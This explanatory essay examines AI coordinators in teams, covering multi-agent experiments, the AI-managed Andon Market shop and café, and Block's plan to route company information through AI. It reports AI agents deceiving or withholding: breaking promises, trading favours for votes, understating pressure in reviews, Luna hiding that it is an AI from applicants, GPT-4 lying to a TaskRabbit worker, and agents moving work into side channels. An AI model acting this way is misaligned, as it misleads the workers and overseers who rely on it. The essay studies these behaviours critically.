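A coordinator can also be known to everyone while its decisions stay hidden. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied this with a game for five agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that puts in *c* tokens ends the round with

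20 − *c* + 0.32 × (the total in the pool).

If all five agents contribute all their tokens, each ends with 32. An agent that keeps its tokens while the other four contribute all of theirs ends with 45.6, so each agent has an incentive to keep its tokens.

One agent is the manager and sees how much each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend tokens to punish or reward individual agents, and each token it spends takes three from an agent or gives it three. In the main version, the agents elect a manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, the candidates make speeches and send private offers to voters, and whoever gets the most votes wins.

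Agents can publicly announce how many tokens they intend to contribute. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the actual contribution differed by more than 5 tokens or 25%. They compared three kinds of punishment. Everyone saw public punishments and the manager's reasons for them, while only the target saw hidden ones. In the anonymous kind, the target saw only that it had lost tokens.

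| Model | Broken promises, public punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Under hidden punishment, Claude broke 0.6% of its promises, Grok 2.6% and Gemini 11.3%. Gemini was less honest when the target knew who had punished it than when it didn't, which is odd if secrecy caused the dishonesty. Each condition had only five trials per model, and Seyedin and colleagues don't estimate how much the results vary, so a rise from 0% to 2% could be chance. The hidden punishment was also barely anonymous, since only the manager could punish anyone.

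Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest. But the workers were equally accountable in all three conditions, because the manager always saw what they contributed. Only the manager's own conduct became harder to see. Public punishment may work as a warning, since an agent that sees another lose tokens for a broken promise learns what the manager will not accept. False promises fooled the other workers but not the manager, so a manager who kept quiet about them would be the only one who knew whom to trust.

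Even without a manager, private channels worked less well than public ones. Agents put something into the pool 59% of the time on average with no communication, 70% when they could write only privately, and 92% when they could speak publicly. Gemini contributed less often with private messages (31.5%) than with none (55.5%). The whole group can't learn from a private promise what everyone else intends to do.

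Elections rarely removed a manager. Teams of identical models never replaced the first manager they elected, and mixed teams did so in only 4 of 48 elections, because the manager's opponents split their votes among several challengers. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering favours for votes. Claude and Qwen, which already made such offers, made more of them, while GPT-4o made none. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

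### What the reviews left out

Seyedin and colleagues could detect broken promises by comparing words with tokens. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) made a similar comparison for a manager's feedback. It simulated a trading firm in which Llama 3.3 70B played a founder, a manager and two traders. The founder received one of five instructions, ranging from a wish for steady results to a threat to cut money from the worst trader every round. Neither the manager nor the traders saw this instruction, though the founder could write to the manager.

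In the most relevant version, the manager wrote each trader a review and also divided 2 units of capital between them, relying on what the traders reported about their own positions. There were 60 runs of ten rounds each, 12 for each instruction.

Explicit threats to a trader's capital appeared in 32% of the founder's private statements but only 0.3% of the manager's 1,140 messages to traders. The manager's allocations, however, were more unequal when the instructions attached consequences to performance. Under the two mildest instructions, one trader got 0.55 units more than the other on average, a split of roughly 1.28 to 0.72. Under the three with consequences, the gap was 0.85, or about 1.43 to 0.57. The difference between these gaps is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.44.

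The gap was widest under the fourth of the five instructions, not the harshest. From mildest to harshest, the averages were 0.54, 0.56, 0.71, 1.09 and 0.74. Without the fourth instruction, the difference falls to 0.18, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.36, and is not statistically significant in a second test. Zhang and colleagues also chose this comparison after the study. The comparison is reasonable evidence that pressure affected the money, but not that more pressure always has more effect.

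The researchers' measure of language is weaker than their measure of money. It matches phrases from a fixed list, which nobody has systematically checked against human readers, and it missed three threats of dismissal that the researchers happened to notice. In the 224 reviews where the tone was clear and the trader's capital changed, the two tended to agree, conflicting 32% of the time compared with the 43% expected by chance. In one of the conflicting reviews, a trader lost a fifth of its capital while the manager wrote that its "contribution to the desk's growth is appreciated". About three-quarters of all 1,080 reviews had no clear tone, so a trader would often have learned little from its review about how the manager was treating it.

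Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the problem as understatement rather than deception. Nothing in the experiment shows that the manager meant to hide the founder's pressure, and a model trained to be polite might write mild reviews in any job. The effect on a trader could be much the same as if the manager had meant to deceive. Kenny controlled what reached his directors from below, while this manager passed pressure down from above, mostly as money rather than in words, so an auditor who read only the messages would miss most of it.

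### Losing facts without a motive

A team of models can also fail to share facts when every member wants the right answer. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for teams of models. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. Only one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know facts about a fire and a supply truck that rule out the tunnel to East Town.

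Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem, and larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, teams of three were right 51% of the time and teams of seven 2%, though on different tasks.

Li and colleagues found the cause by changing one step at a time on 18 of the tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
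|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" summarises what members have mentioned | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Members share a fact or two and a doubt about the favourite, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every member's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well once they had the facts, but they didn't share the facts they held. They hadn't been told to withhold information and had nothing to gain by it. Nobody had told them that their colleagues knew different things, which helps explain the failure, but telling GPT-4.1 agents this raised their success to only 37% on three of the tasks. The secretary, a limited kind of coordinator, helped Gemini a great deal and GPT-4.1 much less, since it could summarise only what the agents had said.

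The same problem occurs with real documents. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built team tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they identified exactly the facts that a correct decision required. Across eight models and 12 document collections, the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the researchers split these facts among a team instead of giving them all to one model. It fell by a further 19.9 points when team members had to find the facts in the documents themselves.

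In those tests, a coordinator chose who would speak and what to ask them, and its questions caused some of the loss. Park and colleagues compared this arrangement with letting everyone speak in turn on finance problems. Taking turns was better by 17.8 points when each member held one fact, and by 31.4 points when one member held nearly all of them. The members with the necessary facts almost always got to speak, but they answered the coordinator's narrow question and left out the rest. When the researchers replaced each question with "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinator's extra disadvantage in the second case disappeared. The coordinator had withheld nothing, but it lacked the information to ask the right questions, and the members didn't volunteer what it failed to ask for.

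*TeamGym* also supports having a coordinator filter some messages. In a set of tax problems, some members had documents but none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21% of the time when their messages were included and 69% when they were removed. Very short messages also hurt performance. On two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens (perhaps 25 words) and 79% when the limit was 128 tokens, with no further gain at 256.

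Park and colleagues also trained a coordinator and its workers together, rewarding them only for good final decisions. The coordinator learned to ask every worker, which it had previously done in 81% of the contract problems used to check its progress. It still did so on merger agreements it had not trained on, but scores there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%, which suggests that asking every worker is easier to learn than using the answers well.

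### What each summary leaves out

Facts can also disappear after somebody has mentioned them. If each summary in a chain keeps a given fact 90% of the time, the fact survives five summaries only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Once it is lost, nobody at the end of the chain can restore it without going back to the source.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a general version of this. If no new evidence enters along the way, a chain of agents can't on average beat one ideal decision-maker who sees all the original evidence. Let *Y* be the right answer, *M*₀ the original evidence and *M*₁ to *M*ₗ the messages passed along the chain. Under a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, called log loss, the total harm done by the chain is

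*I*(*Y*; *M*₀ | *M*₁) + *I*(*Y*; *M*₁ | *M*₂) + … + *I*(*Y*; *M*ₗ₋₁ | *M*ₗ).

Each term measures how much more you would learn about the answer from one message if you had already read the next. A term is never negative, and it is zero when the next message keeps everything relevant. A long chain of careful summaries can therefore lose less relevant information than a single careless one.

Ao and colleagues tested chains on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly alone, but only 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5% in chains of two, three and five agents. The last score is slightly worse than guessing among four options. Most teams would lose less accuracy than these chains did. In the three-agent chain, the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents in every chain saw only the previous message, never the question. Attaching the original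 question to each message would have prevented much of the loss.

The form of the message also mattered. On 50 of the questions, a chain of three did better when it passed along a probability for each option (75.2%) than when it passed along prose (58.1%). Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a case where probabilities are useless. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the right one arrived, even though the two facts together would settle the question.

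The two results are consistent because a probability is a good summary when the agent has seen all the evidence but can be a very bad one when it has seen only half. When Chu and Shen had agents match orders to products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. A coordinator that asks each worker how confident they are may get honest, accurate replies and still miss a fact it needs.

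Chu and Shen also found mistakes by the model receiving the information. Qwen3.5-27B was given a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions about it correctly until they let it reason for longer. So when a fact seems to have been withheld, its holder may have left it out, it may have been lost in the wording, or the recipient may have had it and ignored it. Message logs can distinguish these cases because they show the last point at which the fact was present.

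### When the workers are people

Li and colleagues also gave three of their tasks to human groups. People were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they started with all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% with all the facts from the start. Both kinds of team left useful facts unshared, and the models fell further short of their accuracy with full information. It seems safe to expect some unintended loss of information in teams that mix people and models, but not to predict how much.

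Findings about models as coordinators are more likely to apply to human teams than findings about models as workers, because an AI coordinator in a firm is also a language model. With people, it might ask the same narrow questions, or write the same mild reviews while it moves resources elsewhere, or it might behave differently. Seyedin and colleagues told six models that the other players were human, which hardly changed how often five of them cooperated. But the other players were still models, and none of them complained, asked for an explanation or threatened to resign.

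The simulated workers are a much poorer guide to human teams. Human workers remember last month's policy, and when they are told it has changed, they can ask who changed it. They may have a contract, a union or a colleague in another department. Fukui's workers had none of this, and all ran on the same model, so they might share blind spots that five people would not. A hidden coordinator might therefore have less influence over people. It might also do more harm, because people who discover one can lose trust in every message they have received, while the simulation ends after 15 turns.

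The rate at which honest coordinators omit facts by accident matters most when someone accuses a coordinator of hiding something. Suppose an honest coordinator omits a fact one time in five, and a dishonest one omits facts that hurt its own goal three times in five. If one such fact is missing, the odds that the coordinator is dishonest only triple. If there were four such facts and all are missing, the odds are multiplied by 81, but only if the omissions were independent. They may not be, because a poor summariser can lose every fact that comes late in a long document. An investigator should therefore check whether the coordinator passed on other facts, irrelevant to its goal, from the same pages.

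## Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has hired and managed people at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Unlike the simulated workers in the experiments with teams of models, the shop's staff have contracts, see one another at work and sometimes arrive late. Luna is the coordinator, and the deployer is Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, which tests how AI agents behave when they have real money and tools.

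### What Luna controls

Andon Labs had already used AI agents to run vending machines. The company said in its launch post, quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that this had become "too easy" for the best models, so it signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave it to an AI called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna received $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Customers pick up a telephone on the counter and tell Luna what they want to buy. People do the physical work. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described a store lead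 named Felix Johnson and other attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

Andon Labs kept some decisions for people. It is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, quoted by Fortune (2026), the lab promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", adding "For now." Co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that the lab would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. When a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear, Luna consults what the post calls "the Board".

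Sources disagree about which model Luna runs on. SFist (2026) reported in April that it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and The Next Web repeated that in August. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, lists Claude Opus 4.8 for August. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* includes a photograph showing that, by December, a screen on the shop's counter listed Claude Fable 5.2. The most likely explanation is that Andon Labs has upgraded Luna at least once and that some August reports copied the model's name from April reports. Luna's behaviour in spring and in summer may therefore have come from different models.

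### A job advert that didn't mention the boss

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because doing so would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

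This is the clearest case at the shop of an AI choosing to withhold something. Luna knew it was an AI, and the reason it gave for not telling applicants was tied to its goal of filling the jobs. The launch post, as summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, also presents the decision as Luna's own. Luna's explanation is unflattering and fits what it did. Andon Labs still played a part, because it could have added a line to Luna's instructions requiring it to tell every applicant.

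If telling people that their manager would be an AI would confuse those skimming job adverts, as Luna explained, Luna could still have told applicants at the start of the phone call. If it would also deter good applicants, they evidently care who their manager is, which is a reason to tell them before they accept. Human recruiters also leave unattractive facts out of adverts, but it is unusual to omit that the manager is an AI.

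Applicants for the same job rarely know one another, so they could not easily have compared their experiences, but an applicant could find out that she was talking to an AI by asking directly. GPT-4, by contrast, falsely claimed to have a vision impairment when the TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot. An applicant has to suspect something before she asks, though, and a more human-sounding voice on the phone makes that less likely. The public learned of the practice because the lab wrote about it.

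### The tea and the phone

In April Luna also made false statements to a reporter from NBC News, one of them about tea, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the story as *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). "Lies" is probably too strong. Error is the better explanation, because a false statement about tea does little for a shop's profits and a reporter can check it. Either way, an employee who asks Luna about next week's shifts would have trouble telling an invented answer from a true one.

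Moneywise also reports that Luna saw a worker using a phone on the security cameras and then changed the staff handbook. The information gap comes partly from the shop's design, since Andon Labs gave Luna the cameras and the staff have no similar view of Luna, but Luna chose to tighten the rule. Managers who see one person do something often write a rule for everybody. This spares that person some embarrassment, but the others can't tell whether the rule changed because a customer complained or because the manager saw somebody texting on camera. Luna could have told everyone that it had been watching the cameras without naming the worker.

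### Seventeen late arrivals

A few months later, Luna had lost track of the handbook. Andon Labs announced in mid-August that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which it believed to be the first such decision by an AI. The dismissal itself seems to have taken place in July, according to a Chinese summary of *TIME*'s report, 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026). TechFeed gives the fullest account of the order of events:

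1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote the handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further ones could bring dismissal.
2. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop alone 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass.
3. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider the worker's position.
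4. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning.
5. A researcher told Luna that the worker had already been through several formal talks and had received a written warning.
6. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. It listed the lateness, private purchases on the company card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with two weeks to improve.
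7. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it, as Pirate Wires (2026) reported.

Under Luna's own rule, the first warning was due by the ninth shift at the latest, assuming that the late arrivals were unexcused and fell within the 30 days. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so even if those had come first, the third late arrival would have been on the ninth. Luna had made six formal records, twice the number that the rule required, so it had enough facts to act and was missing only the rule.

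The lapse was almost certainly an error. A language model works from the text it is given, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and look them up again. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes the lab as saying that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it as soon as somebody asked. Luna had stopped looking for it, much as the agents in a chain of summaries stop going back to the original. The lapse also didn't serve Luna's goal, since a shop that opens 68 minutes late loses sales.

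### Who had warned the worker?

Accounts differ on what warnings the worker received before the dismissal. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both say that Luna had issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months. TechFeed says that Luna never gave a formal warning for any late arrival, as does a Chinese account of the lab's posts on the news site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026). The conflict mostly disappears if people at the lab gave the formal warnings. 凤凰网's summary supports this, since in it the lab's team tells Luna that they had spoken to the worker formally, in person and more than once. Luna also recommended a warning, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had known that the worker already had one. However, it could have forgotten its own warnings, as it forgot the handbook.

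If that reading is right, the worker had two bosses who contradicted each other. The lab's people were giving formal warnings, while 凤凰网 reports that Luna had told employees not to worry too much about being late. Anyone who heard both messages could reasonably have wondered which one to follow. In one example from 虎嗅网, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then went silent, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna's reply was, in effect, not to stress and to stay safe. It is unclear whether this employee was the worker who later lost the job.

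Luna also lacked information, whereas a coordinator usually has more of it than the people it coordinates. It was deciding what should happen to a worker without knowing about meetings its deployer had held with that worker, either because nobody had told it or because it had lost the record. One sentence from a researcher then led it to change its recommendation from a warning to dismissal. In this case, the people who chose what to tell Luna and when held the power that comes from controlling information.

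Andon Labs' post openly described the dismissal as "one where we had to remind her to act". Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. That is plausible, but the delay was not entirely kind, because a clear warning after the third late arrival would have given the worker more time to change.

### Seven models judge the same case

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time, and that more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. The lab also tested GPT-4o, a much older model, after someone on X predicted that it would not dismiss the worker. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of its runs.

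Three runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal one time in five will decline to recommend it in all three runs about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so Terra's result does not show that it is more lenient than GPT-4o. Similarly, a model that recommends dismissal four times in five will recommend it in all three runs about half the time.

The replays also began after a person had raised the question, so they measure what a model recommends when asked to judge the worker. The trouble at Andon Market was that for weeks nobody asked the AI to do this. A more useful test would give each model the shop's messages in their original order, with the handbook stored where the model could search it, and count the shifts before the model identified the problem.

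It is also unclear how much the models were following a hint. The Next Web reports that the lab asked Luna to find its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. TechFeed reports that the lab asked it to find the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, which comes close to suggesting the answer. TechFeed also notes that GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing with its users too readily, which might explain its leniency, but an agreeable model could agree with either the worker or a researcher who seems to want the worker gone. Repeating the test with a researcher who argues for keeping the worker would help to distinguish these possibilities.

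The lab ran similar replays on the search for a replacement. One applicant had a disorderly CV and had missed an interview. Luna wanted to hire this person anyway, and the seven models, again with three runs each, mostly agreed:

| Stage | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| The models considered the application | 21 recommended hiring |
| The lab reminded them of the dismissed worker's conduct | 18 wanted to check references first |
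| Nobody could reach the referees, and the applicant worked a paid trial shift | 17 recommended hiring |

The reminder changed most of the answers, so the models could recognize that the earlier case was relevant once a person brought it up. But most of them then dropped the check they had just asked for. Luna did the same at the shop. Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference, and when Luna could not get one, the applicant did not get the job.

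### Did Luna divide its staff?

No account shows Luna splitting knowledge among its workers or playing them against one another, and some of what it did suggests the opposite. When an employee wanted a day off for a friend's graduation, Luna asked the others whether anyone could swap shifts, and nobody could. The employee then offered to work, but Luna insisted on the day off, and the shop stayed closed. A coordinator intent on filling the shift might have told one colleague that another was willing, as in the Saturday trick. Between them, Luna and the manager of the lab's café in Stockholm approved all 26 leave requests they received.

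The shop is a weak test of whether an AI would divide people, though. Luna had hired only three employees by the time of the dismissal, and they share a small room and can ask each other anything. Luna also had little reason to be devious, because the lab guaranteed the pay and, according to SFist, did not expect the shop to make much money. A coordinator with a strict budget and 100 workers who never meet would have more to gain and less chance of being caught.

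Luna's generosity sometimes left workers without information they needed. One employee who was saving for a car asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed after a few questions. People at Andon Labs stopped the plan. 虎嗅网 says that working seven days in a row breaks local law, while TechFeed says that it may require extra pay. In *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* (2017), California's Supreme Court held that employees may choose to work a seventh day if the employer has told them of their right to rest and does not push them either way. A coordinator that approves such a request without telling the worker about this right can therefore put its deployer in breach of the law.

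Luna became the only party able to run the shop, apparently without anyone planning it. The Next Web describes a visit in June by John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital. They tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty had not been authorised to take cash or a card. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, whose instructions contradicted each other, and the mugs arrived broken. In the shop's first days, Luna had also lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. A printed copy would have shown who was due to work. Errors caused both failures, but the failures were worse because only Luna held the necessary information or authority.

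### The shelf in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the baristas and orders the supplies. PC Gamer reports that it often messaged staff on Slack, a workplace chat service, when they were off duty. It also forgot some bread orders, so on those days there were no sandwiches. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, by early May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of more than $21,000.

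Mona's other purchases included 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. They began putting the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers. The lab calls the shelf a "Hall of Shame" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista who told the news agency AFP that he had made it, calls it a "wall of shame" in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

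The shelf does a little of what Turkopticon did for crowd workers, because it turns each barista's bad experience into a record that everyone can consult. New baristas can see immediately that Mona's orders need checking, without having to search a message log, and Mona can't edit the shelf.

However, it only works for mistakes that are physically delivered. 虎嗅网 reports that some baristas emailed Mona before they started work to ask for more money, and Mona agreed. It also offered one applicant more than the applicant had asked for. Anyone who didn't think to ask would have stayed on the lower rate and might never have learned that a higher one was available. Mona need not have intended this, because an agreeable manager that deals with each person privately will pay more to those who are willing to ask. The others can find out only by talking about pay.

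### What the staff think, and whether it is all publicity

One of the remaining employees in San Francisco told Pirate Wires that the job was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He described the former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with, and was more worried that Luna wasn't making money. The shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. His relaxed view is understandable because another company guarantees his wages, but people whose income depends on an AI's assessment of them may not share it. The dismissed worker, who could best say what Luna did and didn't tell its staff, remains unnamed.

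Critics doubt that the shop is a serious business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that writing about it helps the company. A reporter from the news site SFGate found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Slashdot also mentions that the lab had announced it was opening up its platform, so the attention may be worth more to it than the sales. One piece about the shop, "The Artifice" in the newsletter AI Weekly, reads as satire.

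Andon Labs' wish for publicity doesn't make its account false. The lab has volunteered details that make Luna look bad, including the silence towards applicants and the reminder before the dismissal, but these may not embarrass the lab itself, whose business is finding out where AI agents fail. The larger risk is selective reporting. A first dismissal and 120 useless eggs make good stories, but if Luna told one worker slightly less than another, the lab might not notice or think it worth a post.

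Readers of the forum Hacker News raised much the same concern, and one asked for logs that would separate human decisions from Luna's. The shop replied in a post that described how Luna works and gave some examples from that week. The complete messages to each employee would be more useful, because comparing them could show who warned the dismissed worker, what Luna said about lateness and to whom, and whether it ever gave two people different answers to the same question.

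## Block's plan to route company information through AI

Block, an American payments company with just under 6,000 employees, wants AI to route information throughout the company, whereas Luna manages a few people in one shop. Block owns Square, which handles card payments for shops, and Cash App, which people use to send, save and borrow money.

In February 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that he was cutting more than 4,000 of the company's more than 10,000 jobs, saying that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). At the end of March he and Roelof Botha set out a fuller argument in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Botha is Block's lead independent director and a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Block years ago, according to Payments Dive. Because both men hold positions at Block, the essay is a good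 source for what the company intends but a poor one for whether the plan works.

### Why companies have layers

Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent and a leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. At each level a commander gathered reports from below and relayed decisions from above. Dorsey and Botha say this is because one person can manage only three to eight others. A large organisation therefore needs many layers, and each layer slows information down. Firms that tried to do without managers brought them back as they grew, because they had no other way to pass information along.

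In Sequoia's interview *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey said that the most managers between him and any employee at Block was probably five, and that he wanted to cut this to two or three by the end of the year. Ideally, he said, all 6,000 people would report to him. If Dorsey and every manager under him had eight direct reports, four levels below him would hold 4,680 people (8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096). A company of 6,000 would therefore need a fifth level, with four managers between Dorsey and the people at the bottom. To have only two managers in between, Dorsey and each manager would need about 18 direct reports.

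The limit of eight is looser than the essay suggests, since a centurion had ten tents under him and a legion had ten cohorts. A centurion also trained his men and led them in battle, so replacing his role in passing on information would not replace everything he did. Dorsey and Botha accept this, and give the rest of a manager's job to other people.

### What goes in and what comes out

Most of Block's staff work remotely, so their work leaves records such as Slack messages, emails, documents, code and recorded meetings. Block plans to have AI turn these into a "company world model", a constantly updated picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the money is going. A second model would describe customers based on their payments. The system would give employees the background they used to get from a manager, and anyone could ask it questions.

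Three roles would remain:

- individual contributors, who build and run things;
- directly responsible individuals, who own a problem such as shops leaving Square, perhaps for 90 days, and can take people from several teams to solve it;
- player-coaches, who help colleagues improve while still doing the work themselves.

When the interviewer suggested that the AI would make most decisions, both men disagreed. Botha said that managers would set the goals and the AI would help communicate them. By that account, the system would do half of a coordinator's job, carrying information, and people would still assign most of the work. The essay goes further and has the system coordinate "everything else the old hierarchy did".

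Block's engineers found that AI could also make coordination worse. Block's *Buzz!* describes colleagues who each worked alone with an agent, pasting its output into Slack and the replies back into the agent. Individual work got faster but teamwork got slower, and "nobody enjoyed being middleware". In July, Block responded by releasing Buzz, a workspace where people and agents share the same channels (Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026)). Each agent signs its own work, so colleagues can check which agent did something and who authorised it.

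Buzz is closer to the shared facilitator in the hiring experiment than to a system that answers each person privately. But it has direct messages, and the engineers report that agents have split work into side channels without being told to. When Buzz was released, its controls for approving automated work were unfinished, and Block gave no figures for its use elsewhere (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November, Block began offering other businesses Builderlab, a set of tools built on Buzz (Faye, 2026, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*).

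### Results by late 2026

The early results are mostly about programming. In its May shareholder letter, part of *Form 8-K* (2026), Block reported that changes to its live software per engineer had risen more than 2.5 times between January and mid-April. The rate of incidents following a change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. An AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with people stepping in only to approve the release.

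If Block cut its engineers in the same proportion as its other staff, to about 60% of their former number, the total number of changes rose by about half (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5). Splitting the same work into smaller changes would also raise the count and lower the incident rate per change. Neither figure measures how well information travels. That could be measured by how often the system's account of a project matches what the people on it know, or by how long bad news takes to reach somebody who can act on it, but the letter covers neither.

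Profits are even weaker evidence, because increased lending can raise them regardless of how staff receive information. Third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier while product development spending fell 11%, which 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by departed staff. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) likewise credits Cash App and steady consumer spending.

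In early November Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs, according to a Business Insider report cited in Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Dorsey had defended the size of February's cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The November message mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI, so it is weak evidence of how the plan is going.

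Other firms have removed managers too. Fortune (2026) compares Block with Amazon, which cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 partly to remove layers of management, and with Meta, whose AI team has 50 employees for each manager. Neither example shows AI taking over the managers' information work. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, expects companies to include AI agents on their organisation charts. She said in October that she had heard of a couple of firms already doing so (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

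### Who controls the answers

Removing the chain of managers removes their decisions about what to pass on. Kenny's directors could have asked an AI system what his analysts thought of each computer. Botha complained in the interview that people in hierarchies jockey for position and that it is not always clear what is true. He wants a system that is "just ground truth". A system that reads the original documents also avoids losing information through repeated summaries.

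The documents are not quite ground truth, however, because people with agendas write them. Pettigrew valued his firm's files because they had been written for other readers. Employees who know that the chief executive can query their messages may write some of them with him in mind and save awkward remarks for a phone call. Managers also sometimes protect people by filtering information, such as the reason for an employee's sick leave. A system that has read the employee's message would need a rule to withhold that reason too.

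Mistakes would also spread further. A manager who plays down bad news misleads his superiors about one team, but a model that tends to lose the caveats in long documents could mislead them about every team at once. Without other managers' reports, they may have nothing to check the model's account against.

Block's system has to share information selectively, and somebody has to decide what it may tell each person. Salaries, legal advice and customers' records have to stay private, and American rules limit what a listed company may tell some investors before others. Dorsey acknowledged those rules when he suggested letting financial analysts query the company.

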